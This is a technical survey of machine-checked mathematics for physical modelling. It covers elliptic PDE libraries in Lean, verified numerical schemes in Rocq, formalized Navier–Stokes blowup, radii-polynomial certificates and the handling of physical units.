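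Continuity follows from Harnack's inequality. Let $K$ be the Harnack factor, and let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest values of $u$ on a ball. Applying the inequality to $M-u$ and $u-m$ and adding the results shows that, on the ball of half the radius, the spread of values is at most $(K-1)/(K+1)$ times $M-m$. For $K=3$, the spread at least halves each time the radius halves. For $K=100$, the radius must halve 35 times, shrinking by a factor of more than ten billion, to guarantee that the spread halves. The formal theorem therefore gives an exponent of continuity that may be as small as $e^{-C\sqrt\Lambda}$, with a new constant $C$. It proves that the temperature in a composite is continuous, but when the materials conduct heat very differently, the exponent is too small to tell an engineer much. No better bound in terms of $\Lambda$ is known in three or more dimensions.

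All theorems require dimension $d\ge3$, because the exponent $2d/(d-2)$ from the Sobolev inequality is infinite at $d=2$. Armstrong and Kempe point out that one can treat a plane problem as a three-dimensional one in which nothing depends on the third coordinate. The theorems do not include that argument, so anyone modeling a thin plate has to formalize it.

About 20,000 lines of the project are a library of Sobolev spaces on bounded domains. The library stores each function together with a chosen weak gradient, where textbooks only state that one exists, because later proofs need the same gradient again. To apply mathlib's whole-space inequalities to a ball, Armstrong and Kempe extend the function beyond the ball by reflecting it in the sphere. Proving that this preserves weak derivatives was one of the longest parts. They also avoided mathlib's $L^p$ spaces, whose elements are classes of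 functions equal outside a set of measure zero, because Lean sometimes ran out of resources while converting between functions and classes. All constants are explicit formulas in the dimension.

### Existence, resonance and smoothness

Armstrong and Kempe's theorems start from a weak solution and don't show that there is one. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens (2026), in *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4*, supplied existence in September, for the more general equation

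$$-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)+b\cdot\nabla u+c\,u=f ,$$

with $u=0$ on the boundary. The term with $b$ describes heat carried along by a current, and the term with $c$ describes loss in proportion to temperature.

If $b=0$ and $c\ge0$, the Lax–Milgram theorem gives a unique weak solution on every bounded set, however jagged. Coercivity comes from Poincaré's inequality, which bounds a function in $H^1_0$ by its gradient. Take the unit square. Along any horizontal line $u$ starts at 0, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\int u^2\le\frac12\int(\partial_1u)^2$. The same holds for vertical lines. Averaging the two over the square yields

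$$\|u\|^2\le\tfrac14\,\|\nabla u\|^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the $L^2$ norm, so the Poincaré constant is $1/2$. In general it is $L/\sqrt{2n}$ for a box in $n$ dimensions with longest side $L$.

Now let the conductivity be at least $\lambda=1$. The squared $H^1$ norm of $u$ is

$$\|u\|^2+\|\nabla u\|^2\le 1.25\,\|\nabla u\|^2\le1.25\int f\,u\le1.25\,\|f\|\,\|u\|_{H^1},$$

and therefore $\|u\|_{H^1}\le1.25\,\|f\|$. The bound is crude. Using Poincaré's inequality a second time, on the factor $u$ in $\int fu$, gives $\|\nabla u\|\le\frac12\|f\|$ and $\|u\|\le\frac14\|f\|$, which improves 1.25 to 0.56. For constant conductivity 1 the best factor is 0.23, attained when $f=\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y)$.

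The formal theorem for bounded sets guarantees only that some constant exists. To get the value 1.25 in Lean, a user has to take it from the separate theorem about boxes and insert it into a more abstract version of the existence theorem.

A safety limit usually applies at every point, and a bound on the $H^1$ norm cannot guarantee one, because in two or more dimensions $H^1$ contains unbounded functions. The library's maximum principle is better suited to this. If $-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)\le0$, so that nothing inside supplies heat, then $u$ nowhere exceeds its maximum on the boundary. In the unit square with conductivity 1, heating of at most $F$ per unit area, and $u=0$ on the boundary, $u$ can be compared with $w=\frac12F\,x(1-x)$. Since $-\Delta w=F$ and $w\ge0$ on the boundary, applying the principle to $u-w$ gives $u\le w\le F/8$ everywhere. For uniform heating at rate $F$, the true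 maximum is about $0.074\,F$, so the bound is less than twice as large.

When the form isn't coercive, existence can fail. The shape of a drum that vibrates steadily under a periodic push satisfies $-\Delta u=s\,u+f$, where $s$ grows with the square of the frequency. On the unit square the first resonance is at $s=2\pi^2\approx19.7$. At that value the equation with $f=0$ has the solution $\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y)$, and the driven equation has a solution only if $f$ is orthogonal to this function. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens proved the general result, known as the Fredholm alternative, that either the equation with $f=0$ has a non-zero solution or the equation has exactly one solution for every $f$. They also proved that the values of $s$ for which the first case holds form a countable set with finitely many members below any bound.

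Their regularity theorems assume smoother coefficients than Armstrong and Kempe's and reach stronger conclusions. If $a$ has a continuous derivative and $b$ and $c$ are bounded, then $u$ has second weak derivatives in $L^2$ away from the boundary. The proof bounds the quotients $(\nabla u(x+h)-\nabla u(x))/h$ in $L^2$, uniformly in $h$, and passes to the limit. Repeating the argument gives more derivatives of $u$ when the data have them, and if the data are smooth, $u$ is smooth in the interior. These theorems don't apply to the two-material wall, because its $a$ doesn't have a continuous derivative.

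Reviewing their regularity estimates, Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens found that all of them had the quantifiers in the wrong order. In outline, for a solution $u$ with source $f$:

```
∀ f u, ∃ C, norm₂ u ≤ C * (‖f‖ + ‖u‖)     -- empty: C may depend on u
∃ C, ∀ f u, norm₂ u ≤ C * (‖f‖ + ‖u‖)     -- the theorem
```

Here `norm₂` includes the second derivatives. In the first line, `C` can depend on `u`, so the inequality does not bound anything. Lean had accepted the proofs, and the statements were corrected before the paper was written.

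### Four versions of the same spaces

Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens built their Sobolev spaces independently of Armstrong and Kempe. They define an element of $H^1$ as a list of $L^2$ classes, one for the function and one for each partial derivative. The space is a closed subspace of a product of $L^2$ spaces, so proving that it is a Hilbert space takes almost no extra work, which suits Lax–Milgram. Armstrong and Kempe instead use functions with chosen gradients, which suit long chains of estimates. Doll's Sobolev spaces, now in mathlib, are a third version, defined only on the whole space.

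mathlib's own version for domains is the fourth. Rothgang (2026), in *Towards the formalisation of PDEs in analysis*, reported in May that mathlib had classical and tempered distributions but no file on PDEs, and that work with Nuccio and van Doorn on Sobolev spaces had reached 400 merged lines, with 1,200 in progress. They define membership in the space as a property of an ordinary function, because then $(f+g)(x)=f(x)+g(x)$ holds at every $x$. Completeness, the density of smooth functions and the Sobolev embedding theorem were still to come.

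The duplication matters because the two 2026 libraries complement each other. A modeller could take the existence of the steady temperature in a composite body from the first, and its continuity wherever there is no heat source from the second. To combine them, the modeller would have to prove that an element of one $H^1$ gives an element of the other, and rescale the continuity theorem from the unit ball. Both steps are routine on paper. In Lean, the two projects must also be brought to the same version of mathlib, since the first uses a release candidate of Lean 4.29 and the second a release candidate of Lean 4.31. If the conductivity matrix isn't symmetric, the two definitions of the upper bound $\Lambda$ also differ.

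### Boundaries and time

Neither library proves that the solution is smooth up to the boundary. This is the nearest unfinished goal for Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, who have formalized the geometry of the half-ball and the test functions, but not the estimate for second derivatives perpendicular to the boundary. They also list Schauder theory, which transfers the continuity of the coefficients to the solution's second derivatives, as missing apart from one preliminary result.

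For the tank there is a more basic gap. Its wall loses heat to the room instead of being held at a fixed temperature, so the weak equation contains an integral over the wall. This requires boundary values, called traces, for functions in $H^1$, as well as a divergence theorem with a surface integral. mathlib had no divergence theorem of this kind in September 2026. A geometry library by Chow, Liao and Qin has one for curved spaces with a boundary, but the link to the ordinary surface integral is a hypothesis that the user must prove.

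Time raises other problems. In May Rothgang called it easily doable to verify the fundamental solution of the heat equation, which in one dimension is

$$\Phi(x,t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi t}}\,e^{-x^2/(4t)} .$$

Both $\partial_t\Phi$ and $\partial_x^2\Phi$ equal $\Phi\cdot\big(\frac{x^2}{4t^2}-\frac1{2t}\big)$, so $\Phi$ solves the heat equation by direct calculation, and MathFin already contains a verified version of this calculation for option prices. A tank with walls needs a general existence theorem. The obvious way to prove one is to expand the temperature in the eigenfunctions of the steady problem, each of which decays at its own rate. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens have proved that the eigenfunctions span a dense subspace, but they have not yet assembled them into one basis or proved that the rates tend to infinity. If a solution exists, bounding its decay is easier. With conductivity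 1 and no heating, $\frac{d}{dt}\|u\|^2=-2\|\nabla u\|^2\le-8\|u\|^2$ on the unit square, so $\|u\|$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-4t}$. The best possible rate is $2\pi^2$, about five times larger.

Years ago, Coquelicot users differentiated the formula that solves the wave equation on a line. In three dimensions the solution is an average over an expanding sphere, and Rothgang notes that verifying it needs some form of Stokes' theorem. There seems to be no published machine-checked existence theorem for Maxwell's equations as of November 2026.

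Such negative findings have become less reliable, because mathematicians can formalize theorems without any library's maintainers knowing. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that more than a dozen mathematicians in one research community have verified their papers with AI since February. Taylor also describes using Lean to check the separate parts of PDE papers of over 100 pages, such as the linear theory and the energy estimates, before fitting them together.

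### Fluids

Warm liquid in a tank also moves. The standard model of an incompressible fluid is the Navier–Stokes system,

$$\partial_tu+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\Delta u+\nabla p=f,\qquad\nabla\cdot u=0,$$

in which $u$ is now the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu>0$ the viscosity and $f$ an external force. The system is nonlinear because the fluid carries its own velocity along. Whether smooth flows in three dimensions stay smooth was one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they need not, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

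OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every viscosity $\nu>0$, there is a force $f$ and a flow driven by it that starts from rest, is smooth for all times $t<1$, and has a maximum speed that becomes unbounded as $t$ approaches 1. The force is smooth in space and time and vanishes outside a bounded region of both. The flow stays inside a fixed bounded region, and its kinetic energy stays bounded. Therefore, no smooth flow that starts from rest under the same force exists for all time with bounded energy. This is alternative (C) in the official problem, and (D) is its counterpart for periodic flows. The theorem doesn't settle alternatives (A) and (B), which concern fluids without an external force.

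Solutions are easy to produce when a force is allowed, since one can pick any incompressible flow and define the force $f$ as whatever is left over in the equation. The hard part is keeping $f$ smooth at the moment when the flow stops being smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that draws fluid inwards and expels it along the axis. If $\tau=1-t$ is the time left, the vortex core's radius shrinks like $\tau^{1/2}$, its height shrinks like $\tau^{1/2-h}$, and its speed grows like $\tau^{-1/2-h}$, with a fixed $h$ below $1/100$. When $\tau$ falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes about 100 times narrower and slightly more than 100 times faster. Its energy still falls, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows. A ring around the core would need an infinite force to balance the equation. Small waves placed in this ring grow by taking energy from the vortex, and the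 momentum they carry cancels the infinite part.

GPT-6 Astra formalized the proof in Lean in a further 17 hours. According to the README of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the formal theorems follow the official alternatives in stating that, for every viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no global smooth solution exists or, on the whole of space, no global smooth solution with bounded energy. The paper's stronger statement also includes the start from rest and the shrinking vortex. The README doesn't list the axioms used, but anyone who builds the project can print them with `#print axioms`. The README also explains how to check the result with *Comparator*, a tool that can run the proof through a second kernel written independently of Lean's.

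Given this result, someone modeling a stirred tank cannot assume that a smooth force alone guarantees a smooth solution to the three-dimensional equations for as long as the model runs. A proof about the tank has to establish that such a solution exists for the particular force and time span.

Weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations are known to exist for all time. Jean Leray constructed them in 1934 and showed that they satisfy an energy inequality. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a project from July 2026, proves that they exist in a periodic box and in the whole space, using only Lean's three standard axioms. It does not prove smoothness or uniqueness. Albritton, Brué and Colombo had already proved on paper that two different solutions of this kind can start from rest under the same force, although their force is singular at the initial time. A safety theorem based on weak solutions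 must therefore cover every weak solution with the given data, because there may be more than one.

The same OpenAI repository contains a proof of blowup without an external force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity. The Next Web reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge published Lean-checked blowup results for three nonlinear systems at the same time. These are the Euler equations, a model of flow through porous material, and the two-dimensional Boussinesq system, which describes a fluid that moves because its warm parts rise. The formal results for the equations closest to a heated tank therefore include an example of blowup, but a general theorem that ordinary flows behave well is harder to find.

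## From equations to computed numbers: discretisation and rounding errors

A theorem that a solution exists does not tell an engineer what a computer will print. Take the tank without noise, starting at 20 degrees, with a steady temperature of 60 and a rate of return of 0.1 per hour. Euler's method advances the temperature in steps of length $h$:

$$T_{k+1}=T_k-0.1\,h\,(T_k-60).$$

With $h=1$ hour, ten steps give 46.05 degrees, but the true solution is 45.28. The difference is discretisation error, which comes from replacing the differential equation by finitely many steps. The computer also introduces rounding error, because it keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, this error stays below a ten-thousandth of a degree here. The code may also implement the method incorrectly. For example, a loop that runs once too often gives 47.45 degrees,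 1.4 degrees more than Euler's method gives after ten steps. So a proof about the printed number has to bound both errors and show that the code implements the method.

### A C program for the wave equation

Sylvie Boldo, François Clément, Jean-Christophe Filliâtre, Micaela Mayero, Guillaume Melquiond and Pierre Weis did all of this for a short C program. Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011), in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, believed that nobody had done it before for a program of this kind. The program computes the displacement $p$ of a string tied down at both ends, which obeys

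$$\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial t^2}=c^2\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial x^2}.$$

It stores $p$ at points $\Delta x$ apart and at times $\Delta t$ apart. If $p_i^k$ is the value at point $i$ and time step $k$, the program replaces both second derivatives by differences, which gives

$$p_i^{k+1}=2p_i^k-p_i^{k-1}+a\,(p_{i+1}^k-2p_i^k+p_{i-1}^k),\qquad a=\Big(\frac{c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\Big)^2 .$$

The Courant number $c\Delta t/\Delta x$ has to stay below 1. If it is 1.1 and neighbouring points have equal and opposite values, the bracket is $-4p_i^k$, so $p_i^{k+1}=-2.84\,p_i^k-p_i^{k-1}$, and this zigzag grows by a factor of about 2.4 at each step. An error of $10^{-16}$ would grow past $10^{20}$ within 100 steps.

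Boldo and her colleagues therefore assumed that the Courant number is at most $1-\xi$ for some fixed $\xi>0$ and that the exact solution is close to its Taylor polynomials up to degree 4. Under these assumptions, they proved in Rocq that the root-mean-square error over the string is at most a constant times $\Delta x^2+\Delta t^2$, so halving both steps divides the bound by four. The exact solution satisfies the scheme up to a small remainder, the truncation error, which the Taylor assumption bounds. Subtracting the scheme's equations for the computed solution from those for the exact solution shows that the error satisfies the same scheme, with the truncation error as an external force. A discrete version of the string's energy then bounds the error this force can produce.

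The notation $O(\Delta x^2+\Delta t^2)$ caused trouble because it hides a constant. In proofs on paper, it switches without comment between one constant for the whole string and a different constant for every point, and with different constants the bound could become useless as the grid gets finer. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens later made the same quantifier mistake in their regularity estimates.

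Rounding needed a new argument. The usual tool, interval arithmetic, replaces each number by an interval that certainly contains it and rounds the endpoints outwards. The weakness that led Immler to use zonotopes is severe here. The widths of the intervals grow at least like $w_{k+1}=2w_k+w_{k-1}$, a factor of about 2.4 per step, so an interval of width $10^{-16}$ would be wider than 1 after about 40 steps.

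So Boldo and her colleagues used intervals only for a single update. Gappa, a tool that bounds rounding errors and produces proofs that Rocq can check, showed that one update is off by at most $78\cdot2^{-52}$, or about $1.7\cdot10^{-14}$. They then worked out how this error spreads. It behaves like a small pluck of the string: $l$ steps later, a unit error has non-negative effects on all the points, and these effects add up to $l+1$. After $k$ steps the accumulated error is therefore at most

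$$78\cdot2^{-52}\sum_{l=0}^{k}(l+1)=78\cdot2^{-53}\,(k+1)(k+2),$$

which is below $10^{-8}$ for $k=1000$. That the effects are never negative follows from an inequality about Jacobi polynomials. They put this fact into Rocq as an axiom, because formalizing its proof would have taken an immense effort.

### The error budget

For a string of length $L$ and a run of duration $t_{\max}$, the bound on the total error is

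$$C_e\,(\Delta x^2+\Delta t^2)+\frac{C_\Delta}{\Delta t^2},\qquad C_\Delta=234\cdot2^{-53}\,t_{\max}^2\sqrt{L+1}.$$

The constant $C_e$ depends on $\xi$, $t_{\max}$, $L$ and how sharply the solution bends. Textbook proofs rarely compute such constants, but Boldo and her colleagues extracted them automatically from the Rocq proof. Their test case is a smooth bump of height 1 and total width 0.25 in the middle of a string of length 1, with $c=1$. Over one unit of time, with a Courant number of 0.9, their formulas give $C_e\approx2.4\cdot10^7$ and the following bounds.

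| $\Delta x$ | Discretisation | Rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 43 | 0.00000005 | 43 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.43 | 0.000005 | 0.43 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.0043 | 0.0005 | 0.0047 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.00004 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Refining the grid lowers the error bound until rounding error takes over. For an ordinary-looking grid of 1,000 intervals, the bound is 43 times the height of the bump, so it is useless. The grid in the best row is not very practical either, because the program stores every time step and would need about 90 gigabytes of memory. A version that keeps only two time steps would be easy to write, but the proof would need adapting. In the test that Boldo and colleagues plotted, the proven bound never fell below about 0.02, and the actual error was about a million times smaller.

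To connect all this to the code, they annotated the program with comments in a formal language stating what it requires and guarantees. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, and the tools behind it turned the annotated program into 149 statements that together imply its correctness. Automatic provers proved 117 of them, mostly about safety properties such as the absence of overflow and out-of-bounds array accesses, and people proved the other 32 in Rocq. One of the most tedious tasks was showing that writing one array entry leaves the others unchanged.

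*Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) reports that verifying a few dozen lines of C took several person-months and more than 16,000 lines of Rocq, slightly under half of them generated by the tools. Boldo and colleagues called the effort "huge, if not frightening" and had no plans to repeat it for arbitrary other equations. One also has to trust the compiler, the tools that generate the statements to be proved, and the automatic provers whose answers Rocq doesn't recheck.

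### Theorems that cover many schemes

Much of that effort went into one scheme for one equation. The Lax equivalence theorem covers a whole class of linear problems, but in 2012 Boldo and her colleagues considered a formal proof of it too challenging. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (Tekriwal, Duraisamy and Jeannin, 2021) gives one in Rocq, building on Coquelicot.

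Write the differential equation as $Au=f$ and the scheme on a grid of spacing $h$ as $A_hu_h=f_h$. Let $r_hu$ be the values of the true solution at the grid points. Then

$$r_hu-u_h=A_h^{-1}\,(A_h\,r_hu-f_h).$$

The bracket is the truncation error. A scheme is consistent if this error tends to 0 with $h$, and stable if the norm of $A_h^{-1}$ stays below some constant $K$ for all $h$. The wave scheme with a Courant number of 1.1 is consistent but not stable. If a scheme is both consistent and stable, the error in its solution is at most $K$ times the norm of the truncation error, so the scheme converges. The formal theorem covers only this direction. The word "equivalence" refers to the converse, that a convergent scheme must be stable, which a modeller rarely needs.

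Tekriwal and colleagues applied the theorem to $u''=1$ with $u=0$ at both ends, which describes the steady temperature of a rod that loses heat evenly along its length. This is an easy test because the solution is a parabola, for which the difference formula gives the second derivative exactly, so the scheme has no discretisation error. Their consistency proof also applies to other functions with enough derivatives, but the theorem only guarantees that the error tends to 0. To get a numerical error bound for a particular grid, one has to work out $K$ and the truncation error.

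Difference schemes suit regular grids. For irregular shapes, engineers mostly use finite elements. They cut the body into small pieces such as triangles, consider only functions that are polynomials on each piece, and solve the weak equation using only those functions. For the two-material wall from the discussion of weak solutions, with conductivity 1 on the left and 3 on the right, we can approximate the temperature by one straight segment on each half. The only unknown is then the temperature $v$ at the join. The weak equation reduces to $v=3(1-v)$, so $v=3/4$, and the slopes are $3/2$ and $1/2$, as in the exact solution.

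In general the approximation isn't exact, but the coercivity behind the Lax–Milgram theorem controls its error. If $\beta$ is the coercivity constant and $|B[u,v]|\le M\|u\|\|v\|$, then the finite element solution $u_h$ satisfies

$$\|u-u_h\|\le\frac M\beta\,\|u-w\|$$

for every function $w$ that is polynomial on each piece and satisfies the boundary conditions. It is therefore nearly as good as the best approximation of that form.

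Formalizing finite elements was already a goal in 2012. The 2026 formalization of simplicial Lagrange elements covers a single element, on which the values at certain points must determine the polynomial. On a triangle, the values at the three corners determine a linear function, and six values determine a quadratic one. Joining elements into a mesh, proving convergence and verifying a program are separate steps, and as of November 2026 no published Rocq proof seems to cover all of them.

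### An oscillator, checked in one system

Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved in Rocq every step linking a differential equation to the numbers a C program computes. The program simulates a mass on a spring, $q'=p$ and $p'=-q$, in single precision. It takes 1,000 leapfrog steps of length $h=1/32$, which cover about five oscillations.

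They described the method twice in Rocq, once with floating-point numbers and once with real numbers. The Verified Software Toolchain, a system for proving C programs correct in Rocq, connects the code to the floating-point version. VCFloat, a tool for rounding errors, connects the floating-point version to the real one, and Taylor's theorem connects the real one to the differential equation. The result depends on Rocq, its formal semantics of C and the floating-point standard, but not on any outside prover. Their statement of the equation uses Coquelicot's `Derive`, so they rightly added the hypothesis that $p$ and $q$ are smooth.

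Each step adds a discretisation error of at most $h^3\approx3.05\cdot10^{-5}$ and a rounding error of at most $1.4\cdot10^{-7}$. It also multiplies earlier errors by at most $\sigma=1.0000038$. Over the whole run this gives

$$(h^3+1.4\cdot10^{-7})\sum_{k=0}^{999}\sigma^k\;\le\;0.0306+0.0002 .$$

Double precision would hardly improve the bound, but halving the step would cut it to about a quarter. The actual discretisation error is about 0.0013 and arises because the simulated spring oscillates slightly too fast. The bound is about 24 times too large, which is much better than the bound for the string, which is a million times too large, though a spring is a much easier problem.

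The rounding bound holds only while $p$ and $q$ stay within $\pm1.0041$, but how large they get depends on the rounding so far. Kellison and Appel therefore proved the rounding bound and the limits on $p$ and $q$ together, by induction on the number of steps. Boldo and her colleagues had faced the same problem with the string.

Rocq's Interval package supplies some of the numerical inequalities in these proofs. According to *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025), similar tools exist elsewhere, such as PRECiSA, which produces bounds on rounding errors that the proof assistant PVS can check.

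### From an approximate solution to a true one

The radii polynomial method starts from a finished approximation and doesn't analyse the program that produced it. Suppose one wants a zero of a function $F$ and has an approximate zero $\bar x$. Choose $A$ close to the inverse of the derivative $DF(\bar x)$ and consider the map $x\mapsto x-A\,F(x)$, which is a version of Newton's method. Its fixed points are the zeros of $F$, as long as $A$ is injective. Now find numbers with

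$$\|A\,F(\bar x)\|\le Y,\qquad \|I-A\,DF(\bar x)\|\le Z,\qquad \|A\,(DF(x)-DF(\bar x))\|\le Z_2\,r$$

where the last bound must hold for every $x$ within $r$ of $\bar x$. The map moves $\bar x$ by at most $Y$, and it multiplies distances within the ball by at most $Z+Z_2r$. So if

$$Z_2r^2-(1-Z)\,r+Y<0,$$

the map sends the ball of radius $r$ into itself and shrinks distances, and $F$ has exactly one zero there.

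For $F(x)=x^2-2$, take $\bar x=1.4$ and $A=0.36$. Then $Y=0.0144$, $Z=0.008$ and $Z_2=0.72$, and the inequality holds for every $r$ between 0.0147 and 1.36. The small radius shows that $\sqrt2$ is within 0.015 of 1.4, and the large one shows that it is the only zero between 0.04 and 2.76.

For a differential equation the unknown is a function, which one can represent by the coefficients of its power series. Mehta (2026), in *Verified Numerics to Solve Differential Equations*, presented a Lean proof of this kind in May. Heather Macbeth and Mario Carneiro are partners in the project, according to the talk's abstract, *Formally verifying numerics for differential equations* (2026). The example is $f'=f(1-f)$ with $f(0)=1/2$. Matching powers of $t$ gives

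$$(n+1)\,a_{n+1}=a_n-\sum_{j=0}^{n}a_ja_{n-j},$$

an infinite system of equations for the coefficients $a_n$. A program in the language Julia computed approximate values for $a_0$ to $a_{21}$ and a suitable matrix $A$. Lean then checked the inequalities, including a bound on the infinitely many remaining coefficients. This is manageable because of the factor $n+1$, which makes the influence of later coefficients small.

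The theorem states that a true solution stays within 0.0143 of the computed polynomial for all $t$ between $-2.5$ and 2.5. The solution is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the largest actual error is about 0.002. The solution exists for all time, but its power series at 0 converges only for $|t|<\pi$, so the method can't go much further without restarting from a later point.

The formalization also exposed a gap in the notes it followed, which left out the proof of the bound on the remaining coefficients. Multiplying two polynomials of degree 21 gives one of degree 42, and a correct bound has to account for the extra terms. With the corrected bound, no radius worked until Mehta and the others kept more coefficients. Their first version took hours to compile. By May it took two minutes and had fewer than 400 lines, and Mehta thought it could take less than a second. They want to extend the method to periodic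 problems, boundary value problems and some partial differential equations.

*A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, a separate project by Fengyang Wang, Konstantin Mischaikow and Marcio Gameiro, covers systems of equations with polynomial right-hand sides, so a new equation mainly needs new data. The user supplies a certificate, a finite list of rational numbers, and Lean checks the inequalities. In one example, the series for $\sqrt{1/3+t}$, the kernel itself evaluates the finite part of the check. For the Lorenz equations, 31 coefficients for each of the three variables certify a solution that starts at $(1,0,0)$ for times up to 0.15, only a fraction of the time a solution takes to circle one lobe of the attractor.

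Immler's verified solver in Isabelle follows whole sets of starting points over much longer times than these Lean certificates cover. A safety proof needs this when the starting temperature is uncertain. Each Lean certificate concerns one solution from one exactly known starting point, but Lean can check it without any information about the program that found the numbers. Rounding errors in that program do no harm if the inequalities hold, but the theorem doesn't cover the new rounding errors that a controller makes when it evaluates the certified polynomial in floating-point arithmetic.

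### Running simulations in Lean

Lean is also a programming language, so one could write the simulation there and prove theorems about it directly. SciLean, Tomáš Skřivan's library for scientific computing, is a step toward this. A user writes a mathematical expression, such as a derivative or the solution of a differential equation, and SciLean's tactics rewrite it into executable code. For the spring, one can enter the energy $\tfrac12(p^2+q^2)$, let SciLean differentiate it to get the equations of motion, and choose a Runge–Kutta method to solve them. This avoids common mistakes in differentiating by hand and copying formulas into code.

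SciLean produces useful programs but doesn't prove that the numbers they compute are accurate. It replaces a limit with a finite number of steps without bounding the resulting error. It also treats floating-point numbers as if they obeyed the laws of real numbers, such as associativity of addition, but in double precision $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ differ in the last digit. Where a derivation depends on such laws, SciLean leaves the proof out.

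PVS has had a formal specification of floating-point arithmetic since 1995 and Rocq since 2001, but Lean's libraries are much more recent. *FloatLib* (2026), published in September, lets users choose the precision, number format and rounding rule, and it proves bounds on the rounding errors. It also proves that its fast routines give the same results as the specification, so theorems about a numerical program remain valid when it uses those routines. To verify a simulation of the tank, someone would still have to write it using *FloatLib* and bound the discretisation error. As of November 2026, there seems to be no published Lean counterpart to Kellison and Appel's theorem, even for the spring.

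## Physical quantities, laws and theories

So far the tank's temperature, its heat capacity and the heater's power have all been plain real numbers. Lean can add any two real numbers, so a modeller could add 60 degrees to 10 hours without getting an error. Cha (2024), in *defining the force applied to a mass pulling a string*, gave an example of the problem. If the force of a spring is defined as $-kx$ and the voltage across a conductor as $IR$, both as functions of two real numbers, Lean accepts a one-line proof that force is minus voltage.

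### Units and dimensions

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, and a unit is a fixed amount of it, such as a metre or a foot. The international system (SI) has seven base dimensions: time, length, mass, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. Every other dimension is a product of powers of these, so a list of seven exponents describes it. *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025) defines dimensions in Lean and proves that they form an Abelian group, so one can multiply and divide them in any order.

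The tank's equation, $C\,dT/dt=-k(T-T_{\text{room}})+u$, involves only the dimensions of length, mass, time and temperature. With exponents listed in that order, heat capacity has $(2,1,-2,-1)$ and the rate of temperature change has $(0,0,-1,1)$. Their sum is $(2,1,-3,0)$, the exponents of power. The heat loss and the heater's power have the same exponents, so the equation passes the dimension check, which it would fail without the $C$.

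Many wrong equations also pass the dimensional check, including one with a plus sign before $k$ and a kinetic energy formula with a 3 in place of the 2. The check also can't detect a mix-up between Celsius and kelvin, which have different zeros but the same dimension. The tank's equation contains only temperature differences, so either scale works, but heat radiation depends on the fourth power of the absolute temperature. For a tank at 60 °C in a room at 20 °C, using Celsius values in the radiation formula makes the heat loss about 385 times too small.

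The usual way to enforce dimensions is to put them into the types, as Isabelle's theory of physical quantities and Terence Tao's Lean framework, *Analysis.Misc.UnitsSystem*, do. A length and a time then have different types, so adding them is an error. But types can be too strict. The exponent of time is $-3+1$ in a watt times an hour and $-2$ in a joule, and if the proof assistant treats these as different types, users can't state that a watt-hour equals 3,600 joules. Isabelle's theory therefore has a second, looser equality for quantities whose dimensions agree after calculation, and a tactic for proving it. The repository of Isabelle_DOF, a framework for writing documents in Isabelle, includes the watt-hour as a one-line example. Tao instead lets users move quantities of every dimension into a single commutative ring, where mathlib's ordinary algebra tactic works.

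Physlib treats the choice of units as a variable. A speed is then a function that gives a number for each choice of units. These numbers must scale correctly, so the value in kilometres per hour must be 3.6 times the value in metres per second. The values are still ordinary numbers and vectors, so mathlib's theorems apply to them directly.

Lean thus has several separate treatments of units, and a speed defined in one library can't be used as a speed in another until somebody writes a translation. Walck (2025), in *physical units*, asked in May whether anyone was working on SI units, and Tao posted his version there in July. A small separate library, lean-units, also covers imperial units. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended Tao's framework with derivatives and with conversions between dimensions that agree. The resulting library, PhysLib, is a different project from the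 similarly named Physlib.

### Entering a law

Suppose the heater is off and the tank cools towards a room at 20 degrees, at a rate of 0.1 per hour. A modeller can give Lean this law as a hypothesis or as an axiom:

```
theorem stays_below (T : ℝ → ℝ) (h₀ : T 0 ≤ 80)
    (law : ∀ t, HasDerivAt T (-(T t - 20) / 10) t) :
    ∀ t ≥ 0, T t ≤ 80 := by ...
```

axiom cooling (T : ℝ → ℝ) (t : ℝ) :
    HasDerivAt T (-(T t - 20) / 10) t
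```

The theorem covers only functions that obey the law, but under the axiom every function obeys it, including the constant function 30. That function has derivative 0, but the axiom implies that its derivative is $-1$, so $0=-1$. From this contradiction Lean can prove any statement, including that a boiling tank is below 80 degrees. This mistake is easy to spot, but two axioms that look reasonable separately can also contradict each other, especially if different people wrote them. Krippendorf and colleagues advise against axioms for this reason.

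A hypothesis can also be wrong, and it may leave the theorem with nothing to apply to, like Coelho's hypothesis on converging prices. But a wrong hypothesis affects only that theorem, and anyone who applies the theorem to a particular tank has to prove the law for that tank first.

Hypotheses can also allow for the fact that Newton's law of cooling is only approximate. Suppose that the true heat flow differs from the law by at most $\delta$ watts:

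$$\big|\,C\,T'+k\,(T-T_{\text{room}})-u\,\big|\le\delta .$$

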